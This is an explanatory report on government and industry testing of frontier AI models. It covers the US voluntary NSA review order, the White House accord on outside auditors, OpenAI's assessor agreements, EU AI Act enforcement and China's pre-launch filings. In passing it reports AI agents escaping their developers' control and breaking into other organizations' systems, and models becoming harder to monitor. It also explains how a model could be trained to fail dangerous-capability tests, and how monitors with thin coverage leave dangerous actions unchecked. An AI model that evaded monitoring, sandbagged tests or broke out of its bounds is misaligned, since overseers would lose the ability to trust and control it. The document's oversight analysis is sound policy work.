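As the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out, section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the reviews. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. A review has four steps:

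1. The agencies maintain a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.
3. If the model meets it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
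4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than its public release. Many news reports, including Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), describe them as coming before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations and withheld it from everyone else, so a review tied to public release might never have started.

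Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a company that gave the NSA three days would still be taking part. The reviews cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't meet the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways a dangerous model could escape scrutiny: its developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. It adds that the order provides no new funding, and that federal computers holding details of unreleased models could become a target for attackers.

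Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order gives the NSA no power to stop a company from releasing a model that the agency concludes is too dangerous. The order doesn't mention the US center, which already had agreements to test models before release. The three departments only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

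### From 90 days to 30

Officials had considered a stronger order. An early, unsigned draft would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May, the draft order made the reviews voluntary but gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Trump planned to sign that version at a ceremony on May 21.

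Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each phoned the president between the night of May 20 and the next morning, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies in their race with China. Trump canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. Sacks's call surprised White House staff, who had thought he supported the order, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. He had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, but a source told Axios that he helped secure the shorter review and the clause against licensing.

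National security officials had wanted the 90 days, while technology companies had pushed for 14. OpenAI, however, supported the longer version. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies also build models that the government might review, opposed it.

The cut matters most for fixing flaws. If testers find a serious flaw in the fourth week of a 30-day review, the developer has a few days to fix it and the testers have almost no time to check the fix. The UK institute had this problem with GPT-5.5 and couldn't confirm that OpenAI's final safeguards worked. On the other hand, a short test is better than none, and a company that would have refused a 90-day review might accept a 30-day one.

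### The rules stay private

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, which sets the rules for the reviews, before the government completed it at the start of August. Their comments aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies weakened rules that would apply to them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House then refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when the reviews would begin. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

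On August 4 the White House went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs were also unhappy. A young company that wasn't at the meeting has no obvious way to find out whether its next model might qualify or how the government would protect its trade secrets.

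### Has anyone used the framework?

The government reviewed models before it had a framework for doing so. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before allowing them to return. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model the same month.

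The clearest case since August is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted for review. He called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other evidence is less specific. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part. In September, when the White House wanted new models kept from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them, a senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

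American agencies have therefore probably reviewed several models since August. But neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. The public doesn't know how long the government had Astra, whether the model met the threshold, or whether OpenAI changed anything afterward. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating for cybersecurity and released it anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's threshold is above or below OpenAI's.

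It is also unclear how voluntary the reviews are in practice. The order sets no penalty for staying out, but the export controls in June showed that the government can use other laws to take a model off the market. Companies will take this into account when deciding whether to submit their next model.

### Should the benchmark be secret?

Keeping a test's questions and threshold secret helps prevent developers from manipulating the results. A developer might prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If it had the questions, it could train the model to fail those tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact. If it knew the exact threshold, it could also adjust the model to score just below it.

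Publishing a detailed set of tasks could also help attackers, because it would show them which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. A classified test can also include weaknesses in real systems that the government couldn't safely describe in public.

These are good reasons to hide the questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the rest of the framework, such as how the government protects a company's model or picks trusted partners. Knowing those rules wouldn't help a developer cheat or a criminal attack a bank. The UK institute and NIST's AITE program both keep questions secret while publishing scores and explaining their methods.

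The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't catch mistakes. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This gives the director a lot of discretion, because test scores are uncertain. Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks, the threshold is 50%, and a model solves 18 tasks, or 45%. The 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 31% to 60%. The director could reasonably decide either way, and no outsider would know that the result was close.

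Technical faults are a bigger danger than borderline scores. When Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3, a setup error cut the model's score from about 8 to less than 1. If the NSA made a similar mistake, a dangerous model could score far below the threshold. The developer might notice if the government shared the result, but a company that wants to launch has little reason to complain that its model scored too low.

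Secrecy also makes political abuse easier. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks it makes sense to let operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses before a model is widely available. But he warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an administration could use security as a pretext to block or handicap a model for political reasons. He had not yet seen the final order, which doesn't let the government block a release. Still, a covered model's developer chooses its first users together with the government, and an administration that disliked the developer could be slow to agree.

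### Outside assessors with security clearance

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors, who could check the NSA's work without the benchmark being published. These centers are private organizations that do long-term research for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

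The proposal would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days. The assessors would also depend on the Pentagon, which sponsors the centers and oversees the NSA. They could probably find a broken test or a badly chosen threshold, but they might be slower to object if political leaders misused the results. The public still wouldn't see the results, though it would know that someone other than the NSA had checked them.

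The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A bank with early access to a powerful cyber model can repair its systems before attackers have anything similar, while a competitor without access has to wait. No public rule currently explains why one company should qualify and another shouldn't. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, so it would be the easiest of these changes to make.

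### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the group sued in federal court in Washington on September 1 over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The defendants are two White House offices, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls.

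Two weeks later the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms that companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse
- documents naming the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply, which lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld that document under three exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged or internal government discussions.

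The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark to Axios in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified the document later, or only part of it may be classified. The exemption for internal discussions also looks weak if officials went through this text with companies on August 4. But under the act, a court can't order the release of properly classified information, so Protect Democracy could win on the other exemptions and still not get the document.

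Even if the group won everything it asked for, the result would reveal more about the rules than about the tests, because its request covers the framework but not the benchmark or any model's score.

### What the companies promised in September

The accord came out of a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US center, did not sign.

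The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that hack into systems on their own.
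2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord isn't legally binding, and according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it contains no penalties or technical standards and no federal agency supervises it. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

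The accord was still a change of direction for the administration. Officials had distrusted the leading outside evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often worry about human extinction from AI. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks, who attended the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

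The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the White House moved away from government scrutiny between June and September. In Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its lawyers contrast the order's government reviews with the self-policing of the accord. But the accord didn't cancel the order, and a company can take part in both. They also check different things:

| | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
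|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | Government agencies | The company and an auditor it hires |
| What they check | A model's cyber abilities | The company's own controls |
| Who sets the standard | The NSA's director, in secret | Each company |
| Who gets the results | The government, which shares them with developers "as appropriate" | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows from a bad result | The developer decides | The company fixes the problem, and the committee makes sure that it does |

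The accord covers more dangers than the order, but the auditor's role under it is narrower than it seems. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a monitor to check 1% of its agents' work, an auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a good report, even though a dangerous action would have a 99% chance of going unchecked. A more useful audit would also assess whether checking 1% is enough.

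### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on dates, which the White House then published. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force.

By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline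 before an audit was finished.

The order of the deadlines also creates a problem, because the auditors arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they are supposed to check. They could use the time to warn a company that its draft standards are too weak. But an auditor that helps design the controls will later have to judge its own work, a conflict of interest that financial auditors have to avoid.

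### Who pays, chooses and dismisses the auditors?

The accord doesn't settle these questions, but the White House's word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, notes that the accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her description of the gap is accurate.

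Most specialist evaluators are small, so one large client could provide much of their income. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which also paid it millions in consulting fees. They also warn about assessors who own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias auditors' findings in favor of management.

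Financial auditors have some legal protection that the accord doesn't give to AI auditors. In companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors has to appoint the auditor and set its fees. If the company dismisses the auditor, it must disclose the dismissal and any recent disagreements between them. The accord's board committee receives the AI auditors' reports, but the text doesn't give it the power to appoint or dismiss the auditors. If an auditor wrote a harsh report, managers could choose a different auditor the next year without explaining why.

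A shared fund would weaken the link between an auditor's income and its findings. If the six signatories paid into a common fund and an outside board assigned the auditors, no company could reward an auditor for leniency. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after an explosion at a brewery in 1865. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which now check cars and medical devices. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force might let the industry create its own organization to set safety and security standards. Such a body could run the fund, though the companies would have to give up control of it.

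Money wouldn't solve every problem in AI testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to know whether test results apply outside the conditions of the test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that other evaluators and the companies themselves share this doubt. An auditor may have to report that the evidence is inconclusive, and the accord doesn't specify what a company should do in that case.

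### OpenAI's first outside assessors

OpenAI has given the most detail about how outside assessments might work. On November 16 it announced agreements with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the assessments would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is much more than outside testers usually receive.

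Apollo's agreement is the clearest. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for evidence that training rewarded models for working against their developers, that models do so in tests or in internal use, and that OpenAI would fail to notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

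A different rule applies to what Apollo learns from employees. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes these terms and welcomes the program, but argues that it falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September.

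The biggest weakness is OpenAI's control over the assessors and their access to employees. In many cases it approves each member of an assessment team and decides which employees the team may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors also can't read the company's internal chat, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the assessments over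 time.

Four months is still a large improvement on the six days that three outside researchers got at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

### Staff who criticized the companies' safety work

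Employees can tell an auditor which tests to question, but talking to outsiders can be risky for them. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said working with independent safety organizations remained a core part of its safety work.

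The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, including details that could help a thief steal a model. But the dispute makes the list of approved employees more important, because someone with a serious worry may not be on it and may hesitate to ask.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was in a good position to see how the company turned test results into public statements. But "broken" doesn't identify a skipped test or an omitted result, and OpenAI's reply is just as general, so outsiders can't check either claim.

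Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had a different criticism. According to CBS News, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed. If they are right about their colleagues, the companies are still building something that many of their own staff consider extremely dangerous. Better audits alone wouldn't answer that objection, since an auditor can find that every control works as intended without asking whether the company should be building the model.

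In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, including people who aren't on any assessor's approved list.

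## Testing backed by law in the European Union and China

The European Union and China can find out how a developer tests its models without suing it. EU law lets a regulator demand documents about an advanced model, test the model and require the developer to withdraw it. Chinese law requires a company to test a generative AI service and file the results with the authorities before opening the service to the public. The American reviews are voluntary, but a company must follow the EU and Chinese rules to operate in those markets.

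Under EU law, a developer decides when to release a model, and the regulator can step in if something seems wrong. In China, a public service can't launch until the authorities accept its filing, but the tests mostly cover forbidden content rather than dangerous abilities.

### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act, which the EU agreed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers of models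 already on the market got extra time.

Further duties apply to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate and red-team them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber-attacks. An open license doesn't exempt a model from these duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The AI Office should therefore usually hear about it before the public does.

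The Act therefore makes company-run evaluation compulsory but doesn't specify the methods. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the EU published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to meet the same legal duties in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

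The Code's safety and security chapter covers four main dangers: cyber-attacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, tests the model and reports to the AI Office around the time of release. The developer's testers should have enough computing power, access and time, and the Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests.

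The developer should also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot, because few private firms can test for weapons risks. The developer chooses the evaluators, which creates much the same conflict of interest as the White House accord does for auditors.

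### From a request to a fine

If the AI Office isn't satisfied with a developer's account, the law provides four increasingly serious responses:

1. The Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.
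2. The AI Office can evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds: the documents weren't enough to judge compliance, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Either way, it must first consult a board of national representatives.
3. The Commission can require changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can tell the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the text doesn't make this depend on an evaluation.
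4. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model or failing to make a required change. The developer can respond before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

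Before the first three steps, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The promises in the White House accord are not binding.

A fine of three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales. A company that expected a new model to earn more than that might treat the fine as a cost of launching, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger threat. That power is much weaker against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

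These articles don't let officials search a developer's offices. But according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model.

### Access to the weights, with the logs switched off

Detailed rules for evaluations took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The UK institute has to negotiate for each of these.

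The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the developer can't collect the questions and train its next model on them. But the developer then has no logs in which to notice an agent attacking an outsider, as agents did in the UK institute's tests in July, so the AI Office would need its own live monitoring.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These rules are stricter than anything in the White House accord, but they could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The regulation does not ban such contracts outright, so the Commission has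 some discretion.

The regulation also lets the Commission issue temporary orders, including one that keeps a model off the market. It can do this if a developer appears to have broken the law and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The AI Office could use this power to stop a release, but developers don't need its permission to launch a model. The office's silence doesn't mean that a model has passed an official test.

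### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that came into force a few days earlier, didn't delay them. The Commission's text of the Act, updated to July 27, marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101, which cover those powers. But the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

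By early December, the Commission was publicly known to have used only one of these powers, requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, dates the first requests to August 24. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The other went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

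The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show what legal powers add. After the companies' agents broke into other organizations in the summer, both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story summarized in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The US center could have asked the same questions, but the companies would not have risked a fine by declining to answer.

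Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public record of a compulsory evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine under these articles.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access to the advanced American models it has tested. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that the agency got GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release but waited five months for a Mythos model. Most of that wait came before the Commission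 had its enforcement powers, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a company would obey a formal demand.

American export controls could be a harder obstacle, because the Commission can fine a company for refusing access but can't lift an American export ban. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the controls contributed to the delay over Mythos, and that an unnamed EU official admitted the problem could happen again.

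### Does the law cover models still in testing?

The AI Act has exemptions for research, and the agents' attacks happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemptions put such testing outside the AI Office's authority. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts had similar doubts after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

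The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources described a narrower argument, namely that the incidents may show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

The narrower argument may be easier to win, because the Commission wouldn't have to show that the whole Act applies to experiments. But the Commission hasn't opened a formal case, so the EU's courts haven't had to decide.

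The dispute affects pre-release testing as well as the summer's incidents. If the exemption covers everything before launch, the AI Office may not be able to demand a model until customers have it. The UK institute, which has no legal powers, often gets models before launch.

### China's filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers general chatbots.

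The company first tests its own service and writes an assessment report. It sends the report, its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and other documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model. The national office then does a further review, and the regulator publishes the names of services that complete the process. Companies that build on a model that has already completed it go through a simpler registration.

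This is formally a filing rather than a license, but in practice it works much like approval, because a company can't lawfully offer such a service to the public without completing it.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, covers the company's assessment. It developed from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. It sets these minimum requirements for testing a model's answers:

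| Type of question | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. It includes questions on China's political system, history and culture, so the model can't avoid these subjects.

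The company must also check its training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.

A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the sample is large enough to show how the model does on that question bank. But the company builds the bank, so it can choose easy wordings or train the model on the questions until it passes. The officials' own questions are a better check, but outsiders can't see them or the scores.

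### Content control and dangerous capabilities

The Chinese tests measure whether a service gives acceptable answers, not what the underlying model can do. A model could refuse every forbidden question in the filing tests and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

The content rules also help explain why DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives when the US center tested them. The center counted this against the models, but China's standard gives developers a reason to train models to stay close to the party's views.

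The 2024 document does mention more extreme dangers. It tells companies to be careful with AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these dangers.

On May 18, 2026, China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing. Several government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, are guiding it. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* classifies the initiative as a testing requirement but lists it as under deliberation.

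"AI cybersecurity testing" could mean looking for weaknesses that let attackers take over an AI system, or measuring how well a model can attack other systems. Only the second would test for dangerous capabilities, as the UK institute does on its cyber ranges. The announcement shows official interest in security as well as content, but it isn't evidence that China requires capability tests before release.

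### How much testing the state does

In both systems the company does most of the required testing. China's authorities test more routinely, since officials put test questions to the model as part of the filing. The EU's AI Office can test much more deeply but doesn't have to test any particular model.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Evaluate its most advanced models | Test public services and file the results |
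| Who sets the pass mark | Mostly the developer | The national standard |
| What the authority tests | Any model it has legal grounds to evaluate | Services going through the filing |
| Main subject | Weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and manipulation | Political and other forbidden content |
| Possible result of a failure | Required changes, withdrawal or a fine | The service can't open to the public |

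China's pass marks make the company's duty clearer, but the authorities can set them partly because they have already decided which answers are unacceptable. The EU lets the developer decide how much hacking skill is too much, and the Commission can challenge that decision later.

### Arguments over compulsory testing

The best argument for compulsory testing is that a company can't withdraw when the results are inconvenient. Applying the same duties to every company also protects careful ones from rivals that would gain a few weeks by skipping tests. Virkkunen told dpa that competition creates a clear danger of companies releasing products they haven't tested enough. Under a voluntary system, the companies most likely to do this also have the most reason to stay out.

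The most serious objection to the EU's version is that the AI Office may have too few staff. Its roughly 125 employees also handle copyright, documentation and other parts of the Act. Benifei said this was nowhere near enough for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that the office needed "far more people and technical expertise". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also judged its staffing inadequate.

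In June, the European Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 outside experts to help enforce the AI Act (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate models. It held a special meeting on October 9 about agents that had escaped their developers' control, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But most of its members work at universities, so they can't replace a permanent team that runs tests every week.

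The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and sought outside contractors for work that includes safety evaluations of agents. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These steps show that the Commission wants to test models itself, but not that it is ready to.

In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several research and advocacy groups say they want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the Act's strictest duties depend largely on developers' own declarations. Their criticism is a reason to give the AI Office more staff rather than reduce its powers. Britain has the reverse problem, because its testing institute is experienced but has no legal powers.

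Critics also worry that a compulsory test before launch can delay a useful product, and that officials have little reason to hurry if nobody blames them for the wait. The EU largely avoids this problem by letting developers launch without approval, but a dangerous model may then reach customers before the AI Office has examined it. Enforcement also takes time. For example, the Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine.

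The Commission says it prefers to begin with informal technical talks and uses its formal powers when talks aren't enough. Talks can be quicker than a legal case, and a company has more reason to cooperate when it knows a formal demand may follow. In an emergency, the Commission could issue a temporary order without first opening proceedings for a fine.

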